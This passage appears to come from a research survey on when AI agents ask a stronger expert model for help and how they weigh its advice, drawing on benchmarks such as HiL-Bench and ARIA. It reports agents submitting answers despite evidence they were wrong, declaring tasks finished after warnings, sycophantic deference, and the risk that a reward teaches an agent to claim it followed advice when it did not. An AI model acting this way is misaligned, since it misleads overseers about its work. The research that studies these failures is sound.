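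A simpler program did about as well, gaining 0.185 to 0.276 points. It used one accuracy figure per model, so under given terms it made the same choice on every question. Judging which questions were hard therefore added nothing here, and the benefit came from taking into account the points deducted for consulting. The size of the gain depends on the deductions the researchers chose. At the largest, a consultation earned 0.64 − 1.5 = −0.86 points on average, so even occasional requests lowered the score considerably. With smaller deductions, the gain would probably be smaller.

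### Asking too little

Agents in long tasks, by contrast, often ask for help too rarely. In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent based on Qwen3.5-9B consult the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 up to three times per task. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent consulted it in only 4.8% of rollouts. The agent solved 24.6% of tasks with the expert available and 25.3% without it.

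Cost can't justify asking so rarely. Even after training, when the agent consulted slightly more often, its consultations cost only about one cent per 1,000 tasks, compared with about $268 for running the agent itself. At that price, asking is worthwhile under the rule whenever advice would raise the chance of success at all. Low use doesn't prove that this expert would have helped, but the agent fails three tasks in four and asks in only one of twenty, so it has rarely tested whether advice would help.

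Jiang and colleagues then trained the agent on successful repairs and on questions that revealed less private code. After this training, it consulted the expert in 7.4% of rollouts and solved 37.6% of tasks. With no expert available, it solved 36.2%, so almost all of the improvement was in its ability to solve tasks alone.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* more directly measures agents' failure to ask for help. It contains 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators planted three to five information gaps in each task, 1,131 in all, by removing details, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. For example, one database task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", but "quick" is not defined. The agent can ask a simulated human questions, and the human supplies the missing fact only if the question targets a gap.

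The human helper in HiL-Bench differs from the experts discussed so far. A stronger model may reason better about the booking program's code, but the human has facts that reasoning can't reveal. The designers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so an agent has almost no chance of succeeding alone, and asking is worthwhile whenever it notices that information is missing. The benchmark tests whether agents notice missing information and ask precise questions, but not whether they can compare their own ability with an expert's.

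Models discover most gaps only while working on the task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it saw just the task description.

The benchmark's main measure of asking, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

- precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
- coverage = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task
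- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If an agent asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps, its coverage is 80% but its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

In the original results, from spring 2026, models failed in different ways. These figures are for the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

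| Model | Precision | Coverage | Ask-F1 | Solved when able to ask | Solved with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% | 5.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% | 17.3% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% | 35.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% | 39.3% | 90.7% |

The two GPT models rarely asked for help and worked from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more, but often too broadly to get an answer. Claude had the best balance, though it sometimes detected it was stuck and still didn't resolve the problem. The benchmark's designers classed 20 failures as misaligned with the task. In 8 of them, Claude submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. None of the four models solved more than 10% of the software tasks.

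Newer models do much better. On the current leaderboard of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.33, compared with 38.33 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.33 for GPT-5.3 Codex. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. An agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task, so the best models must now be finding all the gaps in most tasks on at least one attempt. The scores don't measure how many unnecessary questions the models ask.

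Training can also improve asking. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning. The model received 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap in the task's information, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it found. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Training on either type of task alone also improved the model's questions on the other. The model had evidently learned something general about noticing missing information, although each test set contained only 30 tasks.

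The same reward would be risky with an expert model as the helper. With about four gaps per task, finding one adds roughly 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking a question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. The agent gets no reward for completing the task or for finding an answer alone. This does little harm in HiL-Bench, where the agent can't work out the missing facts. But if the helper could also answer questions that the agent could have solved itself, the reward would encourage overreliance.

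### From single questions to long tasks

How often models ask for help in question-answering tests is a poor guide to how often they will ask during long tasks. The tests offer help with every question, so the model has to accept or decline it each time. A coding agent has many other commands to choose from and can always find another file to read. This may be why the agent tested by Jiang and colleagues asked so little, and why the orchestrating model studied by Sowietzki and colleagues consulted rarely and late when left to itself. Models' insensitivity to the expert's accuracy and cost could still carry over to long tasks, because both are harder to judge there.

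The rule needs to change for long tasks. In a question-answering test, the expert's answer replaces the model's, but in a long task the agent still has to carry out the advice. So *a* should be the agent's chance of success with advice, not the expert's own success rate. On the software tasks that Sowietzki and colleagues used, the expert's rate would put the value of advice at 44 points instead of 30.

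Estimating *z* is harder still. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models judge patches written by copies of themselves for 100 difficult software tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches a 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%. Suppose advice would raise the success rate to 60% but carry a penalty of 0.05 points. An agent that estimates its own success rate at 73% would decline the advice. If its true rate is 35%, declining would lose it an average of 0.20 points per task.

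Confidence stated in the middle of a task often carries little information about whether the attempt will succeed, which is harder to correct than a constant bias. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence estimates usually fell as the work went on, by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in five open-weight models doing web research and answering expert-level questions. At the end of a task, a randomly chosen successful attempt had an 85% chance of having a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. Halfway through, the chance was no more than 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

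Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one web-research benchmark, the agent dropped its line of search and tried another at least once in 87% of attempts, and doubt about an abandoned idea is weak evidence about the final answer. They recommend checking the agent's confidence at the end and starting again if it is low. That may work less well for coding, where the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study could barely tell good patches from bad ones even after finishing the work.

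Asking late can also waste help that would have been more useful early on. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from task descriptions and supplied it at set points during the work. On a benchmark of short tool-using tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded 40% of the time, counting the best of three attempts. Success rose to 78% when agents learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 44% when they learned it halfway through. Supplying missing details about input data early helped less than supplying the goal, but the benefit faded more slowly. On software tasks, learning the goal helped even near the end, so the best time to ask depends on the task. The help came from a simulated user who supplied the missing facts, and a stronger model's advice may lose value at a different rate.

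Timing can therefore matter much more in a long task than it did in the trivia experiment, where one accuracy figure per model was enough. The executor solved 48.0% of the software tasks when Sowietzki and colleagues' controller, which doesn't rely on the executor's confidence, timed the consultations. It solved 28.0% with nearly as many consultations at random moments.

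## How models weigh advice against their own answers

Asking for advice at the right time helps only if the executor then gives the advice the right weight. The executor wastes the consultation if it gives the advice too little weight, and adopts the expert's mistakes if it gives too much. In most experiments, models have given advice too much weight, but the weight varies with the model, the source of the advice and whether the model has already committed to an answer.

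### What sound weighing looks like

When an expert gives advice, a sound agent considers its own earlier belief, how often the expert is right, and which mistakes the expert tends to make. To combine these with Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its earlier probability for each possible answer by the chance that the expert would give this advice if that answer were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

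Suppose the expert is right with probability *r* and suggests answer *v*. The probability of that suggestion is *r* if *v* is true. If another answer *y* is true, it is (1 − *r*)*ν*, where *ν* is the share of the expert's wrong answers that are *v* when *y* is true.

The booking agent might assign a 60% probability to a fault in the function that reads times, 30% to the time zone, and 5% to each of two other causes. An expert that is right 80% of the time names the time zone. If the expert's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong causes, it would name the time zone in 0.2 × 1/3, or about 6.7%, of cases where one of the other causes was at fault. Multiplying each cause's starting probability by the chance that the expert would give this advice yields 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the time zone, 0.60 × 0.067 = 0.04 for the reading function, and about 0.007 for the other two causes together. After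 rescaling so that the results sum to 1, the time zone has a probability of about 84%.

| Belief before the advice | Expert's mistakes | Belief in the time zone after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading function 60%, time zone 30% | Spread evenly | 84% |
| Reading function 95%, time zone 3% | Spread evenly | 27% |
| Reading function 60%, time zone 30% | 90% of mistakes about the reading function blame the time zone | 68% |

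In the second row, the agent has strong grounds for its own diagnosis and should keep it, even though the expert is usually right. In the third, the expert tends to blame time zones, so the same advice is weaker evidence. Shared mistakes matter most when the expert agrees with the agent, because its agreement would carry no information if it always made the same mistakes as the agent.

The agent also needs a figure for *r*, either from the developer or from a record of the expert's past advice.

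### How a suggested answer shifts a model's beliefs

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* compares twelve open-weight models with this standard, using more than ten million trials. The researchers measured how often each model solved a problem alone, how often it adopted correct and incorrect suggestions, and how often it judged a suggested answer correctly when judging was its only task. Each measure came from separate trials on the same problems.

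They also recorded how probable the model found each suggested answer before it saw the suggestion. If *q* is the model's probability for an answer beforehand and *p* its probability afterwards, their formula for a suggested answer *v* and any other answer *y* is

log(*p*(*v*)/*p*(*y*)) = *w* × log(*q*(*v*)/*q*(*y*)) + *t*.

Here *t* is how far the advice shifts the model toward the suggested answer, and *w*, the prior weight, is how much of its earlier belief the model keeps. Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1, because the agent counts its earlier belief once and in full. On multi-step arithmetic problems, the nine models tested had weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

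An agent that gives its own answer too little weight can reverse a decision it should keep. In the second row of the table, the agent starts with odds of about 32 to 1 for the reading function over the time zone. The advice multiplies the odds for the time zone by 0.8/0.067 = 12, so a sound agent still favours the reading function by 2.6 to 1. With a weight of 0.4, the agent treats its 32 to 1 as 4 to 1, and the same advice puts the time zone ahead by 3 to 1. The agent would switch to the time zone at any weight in the measured range.

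The push *t* also multiplied the odds of the suggested number by at least 1,000. A push that large isn't necessarily a fault, because an arithmetic problem has many wrong answers and a calculator that failed at random would rarely produce any particular one.

Models gave their own view less weight when a suggestion came as a tool's output than when it came in a user's message. The weight on their own view ranged from 0.00 to 0.44 with tools and from 0.30 to 0.85 with users, and it was lower with tools in all nine models. Models also accepted a wrong number more often when a user reported it as a calculator's result than when the user presented it as their own belief, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. An executor might therefore defer more to an expert's advice when it arrives as a tool result than when the same advice arrives in a user's message.

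The pattern also appears in tasks other than arithmetic, including word problems, logic and physics. Across 51 combinations of model and task, the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. The formula is an approximation, because a suggestion also changed the balance among the other answers.

Asking twice also distorts how models weigh advice. An agent should give full weight to each of two independent sources that agree, regardless of their order. In the arithmetic tests, a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and later messages counted for more than earlier ones. Models did, correctly, largely discount an exact repeat.

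### Why a model's own mistakes persuade it

The formula also implies that a model is more likely to accept a wrong suggestion if it already finds it plausible. To test this, the researchers compared each model's most common wrong answer to a problem with other wrong answers that were about as far from the correct one. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time and the comparison answers only 6.4% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their most common wrong answers 99% of the time and the comparison answers 63% to 66% of the time.

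On most of these problems, the model had given its most likely wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one before it received any advice, and the advice then suggested that same wrong answer.

A sound agent would also find a familiar answer easier to accept. The term *ν* protects it by reducing the weight of advice from an expert that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. This matters when the executor and the expert belong to the same model family or learned from similar data, since they may share errors. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose the wrong answers, but it suggests that testing an agent with random wrong advice will underestimate the danger.

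### Why the same advice can help one model and harm another

A bad suggestion can do little harm on a problem the model would probably fail anyway. On problems that models almost never solved alone, a wrong number close to the correct answer raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it narrowed the search. On problems they usually solved, the same kind of suggestion cut their success rate from 76.3% to 22.4%, and on problems they had always solved, it cut the rate from 100% to 40.8%.

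Let *G* be the model's success rate alone, *P*₊ its success rate after a correct suggestion and *P*₋ its success rate after a wrong one. With an expert of reliability *r*, its overall success rate is *rP*₊ + (1 − *r*)*P*₋. Advice therefore helps when

*r* > (*G* − *P*₋) / (*P*₊ − *P*₋),

provided that correct suggestions help more than wrong ones. If correct suggestions led to success 95% of the time at every level of ability, the three cases would come out as follows.

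| Success alone | Success after a wrong suggestion | Reliability the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 15.6% | None: even near misses help |
| 76.3% | 22.4% | More than 74% |
| 100% | 40.8% | No expert is reliable enough |

The executor's ability can also change during training, so an expert that helps at first may later do harm. But a capable agent should not necessarily refuse all help. For a source that was right 80% of the time and otherwise gave wrong answers close to the right one, the researchers compared simple policies with an ideal one that consulted only on problems where it would help. Compared with the ideal policy, always consulting lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points, while never consulting lowered it by 18 to 35. The researchers assumed that problems were spread evenly from hard to easy for the model, and they did not count the price of consulting.

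### Rejecting an answer and then adopting it

Checking advice should protect a capable agent, but only if the agent acts on the result. The clearest evidence that an agent may not do so comes from logic puzzles in which the model has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check by going through the clauses.

The researchers gave the models faulty solutions and asked whether they were valid. When they could write out their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. The researchers then offered the same faulty solutions as suggestions while the models were solving the puzzles, and the models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty solution in the check and adopted every one when it came as a suggestion.

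The check and the puzzle were separate conversations, so a model never saw its own earlier verdict. The result therefore shows that models don't reliably use a check they are able to make, not that they knowingly overrule one. The check with written working also contained only faulty solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. A test on single clauses gives better evidence of checking ability because it included valid cases. Eleven models scored 67% to 100% on it, where guessing would give 50%.

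Models failed similarly on science problems. In the 18 combinations of model and task with a usable check, models adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and more than 80% in 13 of those combinations. This may be partly because they did little work before answering. Ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens they had for working.

Gemma-4-31B was an exception. On circuit and genetics problems, it adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer briefly. When it had room to show its working, it adopted 45% in the third of trials where it wrote least and 21% in the third where it wrote most. It also helped when answers were easy to check. When the task was to find the matching strand of a DNA sequence, which a model can check letter by letter, correctly judging a suggestion wrong did make a model less likely to adopt it.

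A model can contain the information needed to check a suggestion without that information influencing its answer. A simple classifier could usually detect from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B whether a suggested number had the right last digit, but strengthening or weakening that signal did not change the model's answers. In the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, however, the same kind of intervention raised acceptance of suggestions from 37% to 53%.

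An instruction to "verify the advice" could therefore fail even if the model is good at verifying, because the model might skip the check, or do it correctly and adopt the advice anyway. The researchers didn't test such an instruction, but their results favour making the check a separate step, with room for the model to work through it, and having a program block any advice that fails. For a coding agent, the check can often be a test that runs the code.

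A model's own account of how it checked a suggestion isn't good evidence either. In one experiment, researchers altered the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B so that it stopped adopting suggested numbers. When the model gave its verdict before answering, it called the suggestion correct in 58 of 60 cases, with or without the alteration. When the altered model gave its verdict after answering, it called the suggestion incorrect in all 60 cases, in line with the answer it had just given.

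### How much an expert's label counts

Studies of expert labels disagree about how easily a false claim can mislead advanced models. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) report the most reassuring figures in *PARROT*. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, first plainly and then with a false claim from a user claiming to be an expert, such as an experienced physician. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the user's false answer on at most 11% of questions, while the older GPT-4 did so on 80%.

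The models had already chosen some of those answers before they saw the claim. GPT-5 had done so on 35 of the 47 questions where it gave the false answer. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, leaves out these cases.

| Model | Gave the false answer | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 6.3% |
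| DeepSeek-chat | 44.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 74.3% |

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) found far less resistance, even in a newer model from the same developer. Kumar and Chopra added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. The note overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, and only Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted it.

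Who makes the claim may partly explain the conflict. When Kumar and Chopra attributed the same wrong answers to a user claiming to be an expert, as in *PARROT*, most models accepted those answers less often. The studies also used different questions, so the source is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user also seem to be partly separate inside the model. When Kumar and Chopra removed the pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement from three open-weight models, agreement with wrong sources fell by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the pattern associated with a user's endorsement lowered that agreement by at most 11 points. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to stop it deferring to an expert model. Hedging the advice could help, since hedged notes overturned the fewest answers in all five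 open-weight models.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied the expert's rank. They tested 11 models on questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding a hint that a person of a certain rank thought a particular option was correct. Without a hint, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% on one set of medical questions. A correct hint attributed to a board-certified physician raised its accuracy by 38.1 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 35.6. A wrong hint attributed to a first-year student lowered it by only 1.9 points.

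They conclude that reasoning models are as susceptible as other models. The experiment can't establish this, because they read each answer from the model's probabilities for the options without letting it reason first. One exception to the pattern was Qwen-2.5-14B, which became more accurate on algebra problems even after wrong hints, whatever the rank.

Studies also disagree on whether expertise matters at all. According to Kumar and Chopra, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026) found that a user's stated expertise had little effect by itself, and that first-person wording had a larger one. The effect of labeling a source as an expert evidently depends on the models and the phrasing, so a developer would have to measure it for a particular executor and expert.

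Models may defer less to an expert that is a language model than to a human expert. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that nine friends, nine human experts or nine other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The group was right half the time.

| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models |
|---|---|---|
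| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Some of these answers would have been wrong without any influence, but the comparison between the columns is still fair because the questions were the same. Bajaj and Tiganj didn't describe the other models as stronger, though, and a developer would probably introduce an expert that way.

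### Advice that contradicts the model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models' changes in confidence with those predicted by Bayes' rule. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and answered again. When its first answer was hidden, advice that contradicted it shifted the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule predicts, while advice that agreed shifted it only about 1.1 times as far.

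A sound agent choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the agent's confidence in its own answer. Gemma switched much more readily than that. The table shows how confident Gemma had to be to keep its answer at least half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which a sound agent keeps its answer | Confidence at which Gemma kept its answer |
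|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking because an adviser who is right half the time between two options does no better than chance. Still, the model did respond to the adviser's accuracy. In the experiments by You and colleagues, models largely ignored an expert's accuracy when deciding whether to ask for advice, so they may use this information better once they have the advice.

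After contradictory advice, the model changed its answer in 85% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 39% when it was visible. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but a small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. All of these models are now old.

An agent in a long task can usually see its earlier attempts, which might lead it to keep following a bad plan. This may partly explain why the executor that Sowietzki and colleagues studied sometimes failed to act on relevant advice, but nobody has tested the link.

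Some switching is reasonable when a model is unsure of its answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled each model's answer to a question 50 or 100 times and treated the model as certain if every sample agreed. They then offered it a new option, which was always wrong. Averaged over seven models, the switching rate on four sets of questions was 10% to 29% when the model was certain and 30% to 40% when it wasn't. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when certain and 77% when uncertain, compared with 5.5% and 21.9% for GPT-5.4.

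Under Bayes' rule, a model should defer more when it is less certain, so a high overall switching rate doesn't prove that it weighs advice badly. Switching when certain is harder to defend, although a model can give the same wrong answer a hundred times and would then be right to reconsider. Guo and colleagues also found that models switched more often when the new option was plausible or came from an expert.

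The newest models resisted pressure to lower their answers more than pressure to raise them. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine models estimate account balances from an auditor's case file. Someone then called the estimate too high or too low without giving evidence. The six GPT-6 and Claude models lowered their estimates in 10 of 538 trials when the audit partner or a colleague asked them to. The same six raised their estimates in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure, compared with 4% when a neutral message asked them to confirm or revise.

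Two open-weight models were much more compliant. Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate in all 38 trials in which the partner asked for a lower one, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 43 of 48. Requests for a lower figure from the client's finance chief had no significant effect on any model, so a model that resists one kind of unsupported advice may still accept another.

### From single answers to plans

The main limit of this evidence is that most of the tests give the model a single candidate answer, while agents usually receive plans and corrections. A plan can be right about the cause of a fault and wrong about the repair, in which case the agent has to decide which parts to keep. A single probability of adopting the advice doesn't describe that choice, and neither does a count of how often the agent acts on advice.

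Agents can also test advice by acting on it. If the booking agent adds the time conversion and the test passes, that is better evidence that the advice was good than any label on the expert. Testing could make bad advice less harmful than it is in a quiz, at least where feedback comes quickly. Without quick feedback, an agent might follow a bad plan for many steps before finding the mistake.

The advice in these experiments also came with little or no reasoning. An explanation could help an executor check the advice, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. The models hadn't asked for the advice, either. An agent that consults an expert only when it is stuck has a weaker answer of its own, so it will probably defer more often than a model that receives unrequested advice on a question it can already answer.

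## What follow-through metrics detect and what they miss

To judge whether an agent uses its expert well, a developer can start with the follow-through rate, which is how often the agent acts on the expert's advice. A low rate suggests that the agent is wasting help. A high rate is harder to interpret, because an agent that weighs advice carefully can have the same rate as one that accepts almost everything.

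### Scoring follow-through

If the expert tells the booking agent to open the settings file, convert the stored times to local time and rerun the test, a program can search the agent's next ten actions for those steps. This search takes little compute and is repeatable, but it works only when the advice names something a program can recognise, such as a file or a command. It would miss a conversion made in a different file, and it would count the advice as followed if the agent opened the right file but changed the wrong line.

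A tester can instead have another language model read the advice and the agent's later actions and judge whether the agent followed it. This judge can recognise advice that the agent carried out in its own way, but it makes mistakes. Sowietzki and colleagues used one to sort failed attempts by their main cause. A person who checked 40 of its labels agreed with 35. Ten of the 40 came from attempts in which the researchers' controller decided when the agent consulted the expert, and the person agreed with only 7 of those. The judge also came from the same model family as the expert, so the two may make the same mistakes.

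Partial compliance is a problem for both methods. Suppose each piece of advice has three steps and the agent carries out each step 80% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all three 51% of the time and at least one 99% of the time, so its follow-through rate could be 51%, 80% or 99%, depending on how the tester counts. Steps also differ in importance, since rerunning the booking test achieves nothing without the conversion.

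An agent may also do what the expert recommends without being influenced by the advice. The booking agent, for example, would probably have rerun the test anyway. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions, saw replies from six simulated peers and answered again. Even when all six peers said they were unsure, the models changed 25.3% of their answers. A tester who counted every change as a response to advice would have overestimated the peers' influence, which suggests that follow-through metrics may overestimate an expert's influence too.

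A model that follows advice may be responding to the text itself rather than to the adviser. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested how models respond to a wrong answer placed in the prompt with no source attached. Models abandoned correct answers in 52% to 70% of cases even when they had been more than 99% confident. To measure how much an agent trusts its expert, a tester would need to compare its response to the expert's advice with its response to the same text without a source.

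### One rate, very different agents

Let *q* be the share of advice that is good, and let *u*(good) and *u*(bad) be the agent's probabilities of adopting good and bad advice. The follow-through rate is then

*F* = *q* · *u*(good) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(bad).

The table compares a compliant agent, which adopts 90% of all advice, with a selective one.

| Agent | Adopts good advice | Adopts bad advice | Follow-through when 95% of advice is good | Follow-through when 60% is good |
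|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Selective | 94% | 14% | 90% | 62% |

The better expert gives bad advice so rarely that the agent's treatment of it hardly affects the follow-through rate. More generally, any *F* between 1 − *q* and *q* is consistent with every value of *u*(bad) from 0 to 1. For an expert that is right 95% of the time, this range runs from 5% to 95%.

A tester could measure the rate with two experts of known reliability and solve the two resulting equations for both adoption probabilities. This works only if the agent treats the two experts alike. An agent that noticed the second expert's mistakes might trust all of that expert's advice less.

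Agents with the same follow-through rate can have very different rates of final success. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow an AI system two-thirds of the time when it is right two-thirds of the time. If they reject exactly the wrong recommendations, all their decisions are correct. If they accept every wrong recommendation and reject half of the right ones, only a third of their decisions are correct.

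Agents adopt both correct and incorrect answers from others. In a debate among five language-model agents, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) identified 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after reflecting on it and after seeing its peers' answers without the reasoning, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the full reasoning. The change corrected a mistake in 146 cases, introduced one in 166, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 175. A follow-through metric would count all 487 as successes.

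### Rewarding follow-through

Rewarding an agent for following advice, so that it stops ignoring good advice, can also teach it to follow bad advice. Suppose the agent earns 1 for success plus a bonus of 0.3 for following advice, and following a piece of bad advice would lower its chance of success from 50% to 25%. Refusing the advice earns 0.50 on average and following it earns 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, so training would favour following it.

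The bonus also encourages needless consultations. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time alone and 85% of the time with advice. If success is worth 1 and each consultation subtracts 0.1, the average reward is 0.80 for working alone and 0.75 for asking, so the agent should work alone. But if the agent follows through on 90% of consultations and receives a bonus of only 0.1 each time, the average reward for asking rises to 0.84. Training would then favour asking, even though the gain from advice is smaller than the penalty for consulting.

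Paying the bonus only when the task succeeds would fix the first problem but not the second. In the first example, following the bad advice would earn 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.33, less than the 0.50 for refusing it. In the second example, asking would still earn 0.83, more than the 0.80 for working alone.

An agent could also raise its score without using advice. It could ask whether to run the tests when it was already about to run them, then run them as advised. If a judge model awarded the bonus, the agent might learn to say it was following the advice while doing something else. The follow-through rate is therefore safer as a diagnostic than as a training target.

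### Ignored advice in ARIA

Low follow-through can still be a sign of a real problem, as Sowietzki and colleagues found with ARIA, the system in *Ask Your Advisor*. ARIA's small controller decides when the executor receives advice, and it can call the expert before the executor's next instruction, when progress stalls, and just before the executor submits its work.

At each of these moments, the controller looks at three things:

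- how far the task has got (four stages)
- whether the latest output contained an error (yes, no, or no output yet)
- whether the executor has already received advice

These make 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. For each state, the controller kept the average score after consulting the expert and the average score after not consulting it. During training, it usually chose the option with the higher average but sometimes chose at random, so that it kept learning about both. In testing, it always chose the option with the higher average. The expert saw the whole transcript whenever the controller consulted it.

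The researchers tested ARIA on 50 held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times each, with Gemini 3 Flash as executor and Gemini 3.1 Pro as expert. They compared it with three other ways of timing consultations, all limited to four per task. The first consulted the expert at random moments. The second followed a fixed rule, consulting near the start, near the end and when progress stalled. The third let the language model that coordinates the workflow decide when to consult.

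| Timing of advice | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Failures mainly due to ignored advice | The same, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating model decides | 0.41 | 29.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moments | 2.53 | 28.0% | 16% | about 12% |
| Fixed rule | 2.75 | 41.3% | 47% | about 28% |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48.0% | 58% | about 30% |

The last three schedules used almost the same amount of advice, so timing probably explains most of the differences between them. ARIA's advantage is smaller over the fixed rule than over random timing, and ARIA and the fixed rule tied at 34.7% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

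The judge examined only failed attempts and gave each a single main cause, so the 58% is the share of failures attributed mainly to ignored advice, not the share of advice that the executor ignored. That is about 45 of ARIA's 150 attempts (last column, calculated from the published percentages). The 150 attempts included roughly 417 consultations. If the executor ignored one consultation in each of the 45 attempts and followed the rest, its follow-through rate would be 89%. The true rate could be much lower, because nobody checked whether the executor ignored advice in successful attempts.

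Ignored advice accounted for 47% of failures under the fixed rule and 58% under ARIA, largely because ARIA prevented more failures of other kinds. Failures caused mainly by poor checking of the work fell from about 40 to 26, while those caused by ignored advice rose only from about 41 to 45. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that the executor became much less likely to follow advice.

Sowietzki and colleagues also report that the executor ignored advice most often at the final stage, at a rate of 36% to 40%. They don't say whether this is a share of consultations, failed attempts or all attempts, so the figure isn't comparable with the 58%. On the customer-service benchmark, the rate stayed below 7%, but the judge had only eight failures to examine there with ARIA in use.

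Even so, these failures point to a real underuse of advice. Among the attempts the human checker examined, whenever the expert's last message warned that the work was off track, the executor received the warning but corrected nothing and declared the task finished. More than half of ARIA's consultations on the software tasks came after the executor had already judged its work complete, which may have made it less likely to act on the advice. Following the advice would not have made all 45 attempts succeed, since the expert itself fails 38% of these tasks.

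The coordinating model's 0% shows the metric's opposite weakness: an agent that rarely asks for advice has little to ignore. No failure under that schedule came mainly from ignored advice, but the executor received advice less than once every two tasks.

### From how much to how well

Psychologists measure advice-taking on a continuous scale, the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advised estimate − first estimate).

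Someone who guesses that two cities are 100 km apart, hears 200 km from an adviser and settles on 130 km has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

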